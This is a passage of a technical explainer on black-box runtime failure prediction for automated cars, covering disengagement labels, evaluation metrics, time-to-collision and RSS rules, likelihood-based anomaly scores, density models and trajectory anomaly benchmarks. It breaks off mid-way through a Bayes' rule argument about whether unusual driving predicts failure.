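# Black-box runtime failure prediction for self-driving cars: likelihood-based anomaly scores and LSTM collision prediction

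## What a black-box failure predictor sees and predicts

A runtime failure predictor is a program that runs alongside a self-driving car's own software and raises an alarm when the car is likely to fail within the next few seconds. A failure can be a collision, a departure from the road, or a situation in which a person has to take over. The hardware and software that drive the car are called the automated driving system. Some developers build it as a chain of modules that perceive the surroundings, predict where other road users will go, plan a path and control the car. Others train a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. A black-box predictor uses what the car senses, what it plans or does, and how it moves, without examining the internals of either kind of system.

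Black-box prediction is useful because people who own a car with lane-keeping assistance can't access the manufacturer's code. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) describes a system that uses dash-cam video to predict the assistant's disengagements one to three seconds ahead.

### A drive that ends in a takeover

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, gives an example from test drives around Munich. A development car is driving itself towards an intersection with traffic lights, with a safety driver at the wheel. At the last second, another car cuts into its path from the right, and automated driving ends. Engineers call it a disengagement when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control.

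Kuhn took four front-camera frames, one second apart, from the last three seconds before the takeover and subtracted each from the next to leave only the changes. The approaching traffic lights stand out first. One second before the takeover, another car appears as a pale patch on the road, and at the takeover it blocks the way. An outside observer with only the camera therefore had about one second's notice of the car and somewhat more of the intersection.

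Besides camera images, the test cars logged their speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration and rate of turn ten times a second. They also stored the planned trajectory as 30 points along the path the car intended to follow. On average across 2,549 recorded disengagements, the cars began to brake harder about six seconds before the end of the recording and lost speed noticeably in the last three. Other recordings also cover surrounding traffic. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from cars with driver assistance on ordinary roads. Each 20-second clip includes road video, the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead.

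### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A black-box monitor uses the driving system's inputs, its outputs and the car's physical behaviour. A grey-box monitor also reads messages between the system's modules, such as the list of detected obstacles or their predicted paths. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) predicts collisions from such messages inside Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. A white-box monitor uses a neural network's activations, its attention maps, or how much its outputs vary when it runs repeatedly with random parts switched off.

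Authors disagree about what counts as black-box access. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) describe a black-box technique as one that compares the current camera image with the images used to train the driving network. Their example is a network trained only on highways. It will still output steering angles on a narrow city street, but the mismatch between the street and the training data is a warning sign. Their tool, SelfOracle, measures that mismatch from images alone. But it needs the training images, which an outsider may not have, so Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) note in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* that "data-box" would be more accurate, though they keep "black-box" for simplicity.

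Kuhn uses a broader definition of black-box that allows any input or output, including vehicle state and planned trajectories. In *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Moss (2021) objects that an earlier predictor from Kuhn's group requires state information, which breaks the black-box assumption under certain definitions. Yet Moss's own failure model takes as input the distance to another vehicle and the rate at which that distance shrinks. Moss counts these as black-box because the simulation test already supplies them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which signals the set-up already provides.

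Here, a "black-box" monitor can use camera images, vehicle state, the observed motion of other road users and the final planned trajectory. A monitor that also requires the system's internal obstacle lists or its forecasts for other vehicles is grey-box. Speed and acceleration seem safe to include, since anyone could measure them with instruments attached to the car. The planned trajectory is a borderline case because some networks output it directly, while in a modular system somebody has to export it from the planner.

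### The prediction task

At each moment t the monitor holds the last L observations, x(t−L+1), …, x(t), which form its context window. It converts them into a single number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Whether the alarm was right depends on the prediction horizon H, the furthest ahead a failure may lie and still count. If the failure happens at time T, the label for moment t is

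y(t) = 1 if 0 < T − t ≤ H, and y(t) = 0 otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues define the task this way for collisions, with a window of five observations taken at 20 per second and a horizon of three seconds. In an invented example, a car takes one observation per second, a failure occurs at second 10, the horizon H is three seconds, and the monitor sounds an alarm at any score above 0.6.

| Second | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
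|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Alarm | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Result | correct silence | false alarm | correct silence | miss | correct alarm | correct alarm |

The first valid alarm comes at second 8, so the lead time is two seconds. Counting the alarm at second 5, which is false according to the label, would give a lead time of five seconds. Published lead times sometimes include such false alarms. Cheng and colleagues report a median of 4.2 seconds on a highway scenario with a three-second horizon, so at least half of those first warnings came at moments labelled safe.

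The choice of prediction horizon changes what the monitor learns. Kuhn labels the whole ten seconds before a disengagement as failing. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 140 metres in that time, so the obstacle that causes the disengagement may not be in view when the ten seconds begin. A shorter horizon gives cleaner labels but leaves less time to react. Kuhn cites simulator research in which drivers who had stopped watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. All of these horizons are much shorter than that, so the alarms can help an attentive safety driver or trigger an automatic fallback, but would be of little use to a sleeping passenger.

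### Disengagements as a stand-in for failures

Collisions are too rare in supervised test driving to fill a training set, because the safety driver is there to prevent them. Kuhn therefore treats disengagements as failures, arguing that they are the closest available substitute for crashes, but concedes that not every disengagement would have ended in one. Nobody can check which ones would have, because there is no record of what the car would have done without the takeover.

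Many takeovers are unrelated to failure, as when a driver wants to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light that the assistance system does not handle. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers, of which 6,206 remained after reviewers removed these planned manoeuvres and unclear cases. *DRARL* (2025) automates part of this sorting, and its method recognised 2,221 of 2,400 frames from "casual" disengagements, which the driving policy did not cause. A classifier trained on unsorted takeovers will partly learn to predict planned manoeuvres instead of failures.

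The recorded moment of takeover also often comes slightly after the driver starts to act. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the assistance was still on. A monitor that reads acceleration could then appear to predict a takeover when it is only detecting that the driver is already braking. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, so this matters for predictions made in the last instant before a disengagement and hardly at all for those made several seconds earlier.

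The danger can continue after the takeover. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5% came closer to a collision, measured by time-to-collision, in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five before. Sometimes the disengagement itself creates the danger. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic function could mistake a tiny rounding discrepancy for a wrong location. A camera or speed trace probably could not have given warning of that error.

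For years the best-known public figures on disengagements came from California, which required companies with testing permits to report them annually. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cautioned against using these figures to compare companies (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). Zhao, Salako and colleagues, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), consider extrapolated disengagement trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against pooling disengagements with collisions. New rules of April 2026 drop the annual reports and instead require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, miles driven and, during testing, hard braking. Hard braking is defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per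 second at a deceleration above 5 m/s² for half a second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Such an event would give a failure predictor a more consistent label than a takeover, because it depends on a logged measurement rather than on how readily a driver intervenes.

### Learning from normal driving or from failures

A monitor can learn from nominal driving alone, meaning recordings in which nothing went wrong. It builds a model of normal driving and gives high scores to whatever departs from it. Stocco and Calzana defend this approach by arguing that developers cannot know the unexpected conditions in advance, and that if they did, they would use them to train a better driving network. Nominal recordings are plentiful and easy to collect, and they are also enough to choose a threshold. However, the monitor detects what is unusual rather than what is dangerous,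 so it raises alarms for odd but harmless scenes and misses failures in ordinary-looking ones. Grewal and colleagues also point out that black-box monitors are less sensitive to faults inside the driving network. For example, if poor training sends a car off a sunny road much like those in its training data, the camera images still look normal.

The alternative is to train the monitor on labelled recordings, some that ended in failure and some that did not. Kuhn notes that test cars need a safety driver anyway, so every intervention labels a failure without extra labelling work. The monitor also learns the weaknesses of one particular system from these labels. But failures accumulate slowly, and six months of BMW test drives yielded about 2,500. Manufacturers seldom publish such recordings. Simulators produce collisions faster but less realistically. Whatever the source, the monitor can learn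 only from failures that occurred in its data, and a software update may remove the old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

### How to measure a predictor

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 moments, of which 40 are followed by a failure within the horizon. These counts are invented, but the share is close to that in Cheng and colleagues' highway data, where about 4% of frames were unsafe.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
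|---|---|---|
| Failure follows within H | 30 | 10 |
| No failure within H | 48 | 912 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of failing moments that the monitor catches, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of safe moments with an alarm, here 48 of 960, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 of 78, or 38%. Most alarms are false despite the low false positive rate because safe moments are so much more common. On a test set with as many failing as safe moments, like the one Kuhn uses, the same monitor would reach a precision of 94%. Accuracy is even less informative when failures are rare, since a monitor that never sounds an alarm would be right 96% of the time in this example.

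All these figures depend on the threshold, but two other common measures, AUROC and average precision, do not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall reached as the threshold is lowered step by step. In the example above, random scores would have an average precision of about 0.04, which is the share of failing moments. Average precision is therefore the harsher test when failures are rare.

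*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that, because neighbouring moments overlap, one hazardous situation produces several failing moments in a row and one mistake produces several false alarms. A driver experiences events rather than individual frames, so false alarms per minute of driving reflect daily use better than a rate per frame.

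### Two rules that need no training

The simplest external monitors apply a formula to the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Time-to-collision, which Wang and Zhou trace to work by Hayward in 1972, is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed. For a car behind another, with gap s, own speed v and leading speed w,

TTC = s / (v − w), as long as v > w.

A car travelling at v = 20 m/s, with a gap of s = 24 m to a car ahead travelling at w = 12 m/s, has a time-to-collision of 3 seconds. If the rear car brakes, its time-to-collision starts to rise once its deceleration relative to the car ahead exceeds (v − w)²/s, which is about 2.7 m/s² here.

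Wang and Zhou illustrate the measure with a detailed plot of one takeover. The gap shrinks, the relative speed grows and time-to-collision falls, but the factory assistance keeps the car's acceleration near zero for much of the approach. It slows the car only late, and then the driver takes over and brakes sharply. Two standard car-following models, given the same data, would have started braking earlier.

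The formula has an obvious gap. Two cars at 20 metres per second and five metres apart have no time-to-collision at all, because neither is gaining on the other. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced, covers this case by asking what would happen if the car in front braked as hard as it could. The minimum safe distance, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes it out, is in simplified symbols

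d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

In the RSS model, the rear car accelerates at up to a during a response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the calculated distance is negative, the safe distance is zero. With a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², two cars travelling at 20 metres per second need about 40 metres between them, so a gap of 5 metres is too short. RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) restates the rule that a situation is dangerous only when both gaps are shorter than their safe distances, which keeps the rule from flagging every car in the next lane.

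Time-to-collision and RSS are both easy to inspect, and neither needs recordings of failures, but they are poor general collision predictors. Cheng and colleagues tested them in simulation, with thresholds aimed at a 5% false positive rate. When cars cut in on a highway, neither rule flagged any frames in the three seconds before a collision. At an unprotected intersection, time-to-collision did better, with an AUROC of 0.857, but caught only 35% of the failing frames and warned about 1.1 seconds before impact. RSS caught 2% and ranked frames no better than chance.

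Bad input is another problem, which a better formula would not fix. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers during a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. A rule that uses distances from the car's own perception will not trigger a warning in those cases.

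## Negative log-likelihood as an anomaly score

Time-to-collision and RSS both rely on a formula for danger that somebody wrote in advance. A likelihood-based score needs only recordings of nominal driving. The developer first fits a probability density p to those recordings, which describes how common each combination of measured values is. While the car drives, the monitor evaluates p at each new observation x and takes minus the natural logarithm:

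NLL(x) = −ln p(x).

The rarer an observation is, the lower its density and the higher its score. Each tenfold drop in density raises the score by about 2.3.

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, which makes the NLL negative. The density also depends on the units. Measuring acceleration in centimetres rather than metres per second squared divides the density by 100, which adds about 4.6 to every score. The order of the scores doesn't change, but a drive's score of 8 means little without other scores from the same model.

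### The Gaussian formula

The simplest useful density is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its NLL has two terms:

NLL(x) = ln(σ√(2π)) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²).

The second term measures how far the observed value is from the expected value. It is half the square of that distance in standard deviations. The first term depends only on the spread. A wide bell curve is low everywhere, so a vague forecast scores poorly even when the observation matches its expected value exactly. During training, this term prevents the model from lowering its NLL just by widening every forecast.

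Suppose a model forecasts that a car's lateral acceleration will be 0.5 m/s². The table gives the NLL for several observed values and two standard deviations.

| Observed (m/s²) | Standard deviation | Spread term | Misfit term | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

With a standard deviation of 0.4, an observation of 2.1 is four standard deviations from the forecast mean and scores 8.0. With a standard deviation of 1.6, the same observation is one standard deviation from the mean and scores 1.9. A monitor can therefore miss a violent swerve when its forecasts are uncertain. With the larger standard deviation, even an observation that matches the forecast mean scores 1.4, which is more than a small deviation scores with the smaller one.

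For D quantities at once, the formula becomes

NLL(x) = ½ [ D ln(2π) + ln|Σ| + (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ].

Here x and μ are lists of D numbers, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. The determinant |Σ| measures the volume of the spread. The last term is again a squared distance in standard deviations, but it accounts for correlations.

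Correlations between signals can greatly affect the score. In an ordinary bend, lateral acceleration and rate of turn rise together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above the forecast, the misfit term, including the formula's factor of one half, contributes about 0.5. If lateral acceleration is one standard deviation above and rate of turn is one below, it contributes 10. In the second case the car may be sliding, but monitoring each signal separately would show only unremarkable deviations. Many detectors use only the variances to save computation, so they would give both cases the same score.

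### From single moments to whole drives

A drive is a sequence of observations, and the chain rule of probability splits its density into one-step forecasts:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Each factor is the density of the next observation given everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the NLL of the drive is the sum of its one-step-ahead NLLs. This decomposition is exact and does not assume that successive observations are independent.

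Guillen-Perez (2026) objects in *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that step-by-step models accumulate small errors over an eight-second trajectory, and that a product of 80 or more probabilities shrinks towards zero. Accumulated errors are a serious problem when a model generates a trajectory, because it builds each step on its own earlier output. When it scores a recorded drive, it starts each forecast from what the car actually did, so errors don't accumulate this way. Adding log-probabilities avoids the tiny products, but the total still grows with the number of steps.

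The next table compares three invented drives, each described by its one-step scores.

| Drive | Scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden swerve | nine of 0.5, one of 8.0 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 8.0 |
| Mild weaving throughout | ten of 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Long and uneventful | sixty of 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Summing the negative log-likelihood over all time steps gives the uneventful drive the highest anomaly score, only because it is the longest. Dividing the sum by the number of steps corrects this, but then the weaving car scores higher than the swerving one. Taking the maximum over the steps instead gives the swerving car the highest score. The maximum also tends to rise with length, since a longer drive has more chances to produce one high score, so the safest comparison is between windows of equal length.

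The best way to combine scores depends on how long the anomaly lasts. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) studied five-second scenes from the US 101 freeway, each with one car and up to six neighbours. A neural network forecast the second half of each scene from the first. The scores are errors in position and speed without any standard deviation, so they treat all forecasts as equally certain. The largest error in a scene had a correlation of 0.31 with a measure of harsh closing between vehicles, compared with 0.09 for the mean error. For sideways drift, which lasts longer, the mean did slightly better, at 0.16 compared with 0.14 for the largest error, though all of these correlations are modest.

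When an anomaly lasts a whole trip, the median segment score can work better than the mean. *Anomaly Detection in Trajectory Data with Normalizing Flows* (Dias, Mattos et al., 2020) fitted a density to GPS tracks of bus trips in Beijing and treated car trips as the anomalies. It cut each trip into segments of equal length, computed an NLL for each and combined the results into a trip score. With segments of 30 points and a threshold that caught 80% of the car trips, the false positive rate was 31% with the mean and 5.5% with the median. A few extreme segments have little effect on the median, which suits this task because a car trip differs from a bus trip from start to finish. For the same reason, the median would miss a two-second swerve in a ten-minute drive.

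### Earlier work on forecast errors

Likelihood scores for LSTM forecasts came from general work on machine monitoring. In *Long Short Term Memory Networks for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Malhotra, Vig and colleagues (2015) trained an LSTM on nominal sensor data to forecast several steps ahead. Each measurement therefore had several forecasts, made at different earlier times, and their errors formed a vector. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the error vectors from nominal recordings and raised an alarm when a new vector had a low likelihood under this distribution.

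They tested this on data from heartbeats, a Space Shuttle valve, electricity demand and an engine with 12 sensors. On the three data sets with enough anomalies to measure precision and recall, precision was 93 or 94% but recall was only 10 to 17%. They had chosen to favour precision, and their labels marked whole stretches as anomalous even though many points within them looked normal. In the engine data, the share of flagged points was higher before faults than in normal operation, an early sign that such scores might predict failures.

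The paper also addresses a problem that arises in driving. When a driver presses the accelerator or brake, forecasts of the other signals go wrong even though nothing is faulty. Malhotra and colleagues therefore made the network forecast the control input as well, so that the fitted Gaussian included the errors typical of such moments. But they used one covariance matrix for all moments, so the forecast distribution could not widen at a busy junction or narrow on an empty road.

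In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) let the variance change over time. They replaced forecasting with reconstruction because outside influences can make the next measurement unpredictable. Their network compressed 17 sensor signals into three numbers, then used those to produce a Gaussian mean and variance for each signal. The score was the NLL of the actual readings under that Gaussian. Normal feeding scored higher in some phases than in others, so they compared each score with the one expected for the current phase. In 1,555 attempts by a robot to feed 24 volunteers, with 12 kinds of staged or accidental trouble, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.827 for the group's previous method.

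### Density models and what they cost

A single Gaussian fails when normal behaviour takes more than one form. Suppose cars at a T-junction turn left or right, with a lateral acceleration near −2 or +2 m/s². One Gaussian fitted to both groups has its peak at zero, so a car that drives straight on into the wall scores 1.6 and a car that turns properly scores 2.1. A Gaussian mixture fixes this by adding several bell curves, each with its own weight π, mean and covariance:

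p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K).

With two curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, the proper turn scores 0.7 and the car heading for the wall scores 12.5. Mixtures take little compute to evaluate, since the amount depends only on the number of curves, K. However, the developer has to choose K, and complicated traffic may need many curves.

Kernel density estimation avoids that choice by placing a small bell curve on every one of the n training samples z₁, …, z_n and averaging them:

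p(z) = (1/n) [N(z; z₁, h²I) + … + N(z; z_n, h²I)].

The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. If it is too small, anything not seen in training looks anomalous, and if it is too large, real anomalies look like normal driving. Every new score requires a comparison with all n samples. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (Wiederer, Bouazizi et al., 2021) reports 6.9 milliseconds per evaluation with 100,000 samples and 111.5 milliseconds with a million, and puts the limit for 20 evaluations per second at about 700,000 samples. Using a random subset of the training data reduces the computation with little loss of accuracy.

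A normalizing flow is a neural network f that transforms complicated data into a simple Gaussian and can also run backwards. For z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula gives

NLL(x) = −ln p_Z(z) − ln|det(∂f/∂x)|,

where p_Z is the density of the simple Gaussian. The determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x, which the formula must correct for so that total probability stays at 1. The earlier one-dimensional example is a special case. There f(x) = (x − μ)/σ, the determinant is 1/σ, and an observation of 2.1 again scores 8.0.

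For a general network, the determinant takes a lot of computation, so designers restrict f. In one common design, each layer leaves some of the inputs unchanged and uses them to set the shift and scale of the rest, which reduces the determinant to a simple product. Another design, the masked autoregressive flow, transforms each input using only those before it, as in the chain rule. Dias and colleagues compared both designs with a Gaussian mixture and a nearest-neighbour method. The autoregressive flow had the lowest false positive rate in 16 of 18 settings, but its advantage varied widely. In the bus experiment with 30-point segments, its rate was 5.5%, against 56% for the mixture. With cars as the normal class and 10-point segments, the rates were 25% and 31%.

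Newer detectors also use flows. *Bounding-Box Trajectories Matter for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies one to the tracks of objects in video and normalises the NLL for each segment. Guillen-Perez's Deep-Flow scores eight-second trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, given the road map, traffic lights and up to 32 neighbours. It replaces the stack of layers with a continuous transformation, computed in 20 small steps. To keep the exact calculation practical, Guillen-Perez first compresses each trajectory from 160 coordinates to 12 numbers, which preserve over 99% of the variation. The compression also removes jitter, so a rapid steering wobble might disappear before the model scores it.

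Deep-Flow reached an AUROC of 0.766 on a test set in which the anomalies were scenes with braking above 5 m/s² or very fast rotation. A simple hard-braking rule reached 0.682. Neither figure measures prediction, because the scored trajectory already contains the braking. The model also takes as input the lane nearest to the trajectory's end point, which a moving car has not yet reached. A runtime monitor would have to score the planned trajectory instead. Guillen-Perez may also have lowered Deep-Flow's AUROC by giving extra weight to winding and jerky trajectories in training. This weighting was meant to help the model learn them properly, but it also makes hard braking seem more common than it is.

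### Scoring several vehicles together

Some manoeuvres are abnormal only because of the other vehicles nearby. A lane change that would be routine on an empty road can force a neighbouring car off the road. Wiederer and colleagues' detector therefore processes all vehicles in a scene together, in two stages.

The first stage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It takes 1.5-second segments of traffic, sampled ten times per second, and represents each vehicle as a node in a graph. Each node holds the vehicle's displacement since the previous observation, and vehicles with more similar displacements have stronger connections. The encoder combines this information into five numbers per vehicle and time step. During training, a decoder turns those numbers back into trajectories, and the network learns by minimising a Gaussian NLL.

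After training, Wiederer and colleagues discard the decoder and fit a kernel density to the five-number codes from nominal driving. A vehicle whose code falls in a low-density region gets a high anomaly score. They average each vehicle's score over all the segments that contain a given moment, then take the highest score among the vehicles, so that several normal drivers don't mask one dangerous one. Some of those segments extend up to 1.4 seconds past that moment, so a monitor in a moving car would have to wait for them or leave them out.

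For the test, people drove two simulated cars on a two-lane highway. They recorded 113 normal scenes and 33 abnormal ones that covered 11 types of misbehaviour. The network trained on 80 of the normal scenes. The results below are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Graph autoencoder with kernel density | 0.863 | 0.552 |
| Graph autoencoder with one-class support vector machine | 0.860 | 0.524 |
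| Constant-velocity extrapolation | 0.831 | 0.545 |
| Graph autoencoder, squared reconstruction error | 0.815 | 0.508 |
| LSTM autoencoder, one vehicle at a time | 0.562 | 0.169 |

A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around normal data instead of a density. The kernel density method performed best, but only barely better than a rule that measures how far the car strays from where it would be if it kept its initial velocity. When set to catch 95% of the abnormal moments, the kernel density method also flagged half of the normal ones.

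AUROC varied by type of anomaly. It was 0.997 for skidding and 0.982 for leaving the road, but only 0.732 for driving the wrong way. The network receives displacements rather than positions, so a car driving steadily in the wrong lane produces much the same input as one driving steadily in the right lane. Wiederer and colleagues suggest adding absolute coordinates to the input. For sharp braking in front of a following car, constant-velocity extrapolation did much better than the learned density, with an AUROC of 0.981 against 0.816.

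### The R-U-MAAD benchmark

Two simulated cars on a highway are a narrow test. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) introduces a larger one based on city traffic. The training data are 205,942 real sequences from the Argoverse data set. For the test data, the researchers replayed real scenes while a person drove one of the cars with a keyboard. This produced 160 sequences, half normal and half containing one of 13 kinds of anomaly, with a human label for every time step. The surrounding cars follow their recorded paths and cannot react, so the test covers only the moments before other drivers would respond.

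The benchmark compares 11 methods, each using 1.6 seconds of history. The main measure is average precision, and random scores would get about 0.20.

| Rank | Method | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Graph autoencoder | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | LSTM autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Lane-graph autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Lane-graph autoencoder with hypersphere | 0.53 | 0.72 |
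| 5 | Lane-graph autoencoder with support vector machine | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 6 | LSTM autoencoder with hypersphere | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 7 | Straight-line interpolation | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 8 | Graph autoencoder with hypersphere | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 9 | Constant-velocity extrapolation | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 10 | LSTM autoencoder with support vector machine | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 11 | Graph autoencoder with support vector machine | 0.33 | 0.59 |

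The plain autoencoders score a trajectory by how badly they reconstruct it. The hypersphere methods train the network to place normal driving close to a central point and use the distance from that point as the score. The lane-graph versions also receive the road map.

The ranking reverses the highway result, where methods that scored the compressed codes did better than reconstruction. Here reconstruction takes the first three places, and the support vector machine that almost won on the highway comes last. The LSTM autoencoder, which uses data from only one car, practically ties with the graph autoencoder, which uses data from all of them, so the extra information helped little. None of the 11 methods uses an NLL as its score, and kernel density estimation is absent. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of the task's difficulty than of how well likelihood scores would perform on it.

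### Weighting the score by confidence

An uncertain forecast distorts the NLL in both directions: it hides large deviations and raises the score of ordinary ones. Mbuya, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, address the second effect. Their model predicts which road segment a taxi will enter next, as a probability for each of V segments. At a junction with several reasonable exits, every exit has a fairly low probability, so a perfectly normal trip accumulates a high NLL. They weight each step by how concentrated the prediction was:

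c = 1 − H / ln V, where H = −Σ p_j ln p_j,

and the trip's score is the sum of c × NLL over its steps. The entropy H is zero when the model puts all its probability on one segment and reaches its maximum, ln V, when all segments are equally likely. The weight c therefore runs from 1 for a certain prediction to 0 for a completely open one.

In an invented example, a map has four segments. At one junction, the model gives 97% probability to one segment and 1% to each of the others. At another, it gives 40%, 30%, 29% and 1%. A taxi that takes a 1% option has an NLL of 4.6 at either junction. After weighting, the score is 4.0 at the first junction and 0.8 at the second. The weighting reduces false alarms where several routes are plausible, but a real wrong turn at the second junction would also get a low score.

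On taxi trips in Porto with artificial detours, weighting raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, from 0.715 to 0.756 for short detours and from 0.787 to 0.825 for unrestricted ones. Perplexity, which is based on the mean NLL per step, did worse than the plain sum, at 0.682 and 0.770. This may be specific to the task, because a detour usually makes a trip longer and the sum grows with length. Mbuya and colleagues tested only detours, not dangerous manoeuvres. Their formula also needs a finite list of options, so a developer would have to divide a continuous quantity such as lateral acceleration into bins or find another measure of confidence.

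### Comparing two hypotheses

A high NLL means that nominal driving explains an observation badly, but gives no indication of what would explain it better. If the developer can also model a particular kind of failure, the monitor can compare the two explanations with a log-likelihood ratio:

L = Σ ln [p_failure(y_k) / p_nominal(y_k)] = NLL_nominal − NLL_failure.

The sum runs over N measurements y₁, …, y_N, and a positive L means that they are more probable under the failure model than under the nominal one. In the earlier example, the nominal forecast was 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.4. If a failure model of cars running wide in a bend forecasts 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, an observation of 2.1 has an NLL of 8.0 under the nominal model and 0.7 under the failure model, so L is 7.3. An observation of −1.1 also has an NLL of 8.0 under the nominal model, so that score alone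 cannot distinguish the two observations, but its NLL under the failure model is 8.2, which makes L −0.2.

Penacho Riveiros, Barreau and Bastianello (2026), in *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio*, worked out how many measurements such a comparison needs. Their analysis covers linear systems with Gaussian noise around a fixed operating point, and anomalies that slightly change how the measurements vary. If the nominal model is correct and the measurements are independent, the probability of wrongly favouring the anomaly is approximately

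Φ(−δ√N / (2√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and δ measures the difference between the two models. For a single quantity whose variance changes by a small fraction, δ is that fraction.

If wear increases the variance of a steering signal by 10%, keeping the error below 5% takes about 2,200 measurements, or more than three and a half minutes at ten per second. For a 20% increase, it takes about 540, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to about a quarter. Three seconds of driving provide only 30 measurements, so a monitor can't reliably detect such small changes within the prediction horizons used for collisions.

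Real measurements are not independent, since a car's speed now is close to its speed a tenth of a second ago. If successive measurements have a correlation of λ, the variance of L and the number of measurements needed both grow by a factor of (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²). For λ = 0.9 the factor is about 9.5, so three and a half minutes of measurements becomes more than half an hour. In 2,000 simulations of a stabilised double pendulum, the error rate fell from about 50% to below 5% over 50,000 measurements, and the decline matched the theory reasonably well.

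Penacho Riveiros and colleagues also found that a less accurate forecaster can be a better detector. In a simulated system with friction, they compared a Kalman filter, the standard method for minimising forecast error in such systems, with a filter tuned to reveal changes in friction. The tuned filter's mean squared error was twice as large, but it distinguished normal from increased friction far more reliably.

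## Does unusual driving predict failure?

A likelihood score predicts failures only if improbable driving is more likely to go wrong than ordinary driving. This is an assumption. Improbable driving can be safe, and failures can also happen during ordinary driving.

| | Safe | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The car follows another at a steady distance. | A neighbouring car makes an ordinary lane change that the system did not expect, and the two collide. |
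| Unusual | A car that should have stayed in its lane turns off, away from the automated car. | A cyclist races across a junction into the automated car's path. |

A likelihood score handles the steady following and the cyclist correctly, but it misses the lane change and raises a false alarm for the car that turns away.

Bayes' rule shows when the assumption holds. Let p_N be the density of nominal driving, p_F the density of moments shortly before a failure, and π the share of all moments that precede a failure. Then

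P(failure | x) = π p_F(x) / [π p_F(x) + (1 − π) p_N(x)].

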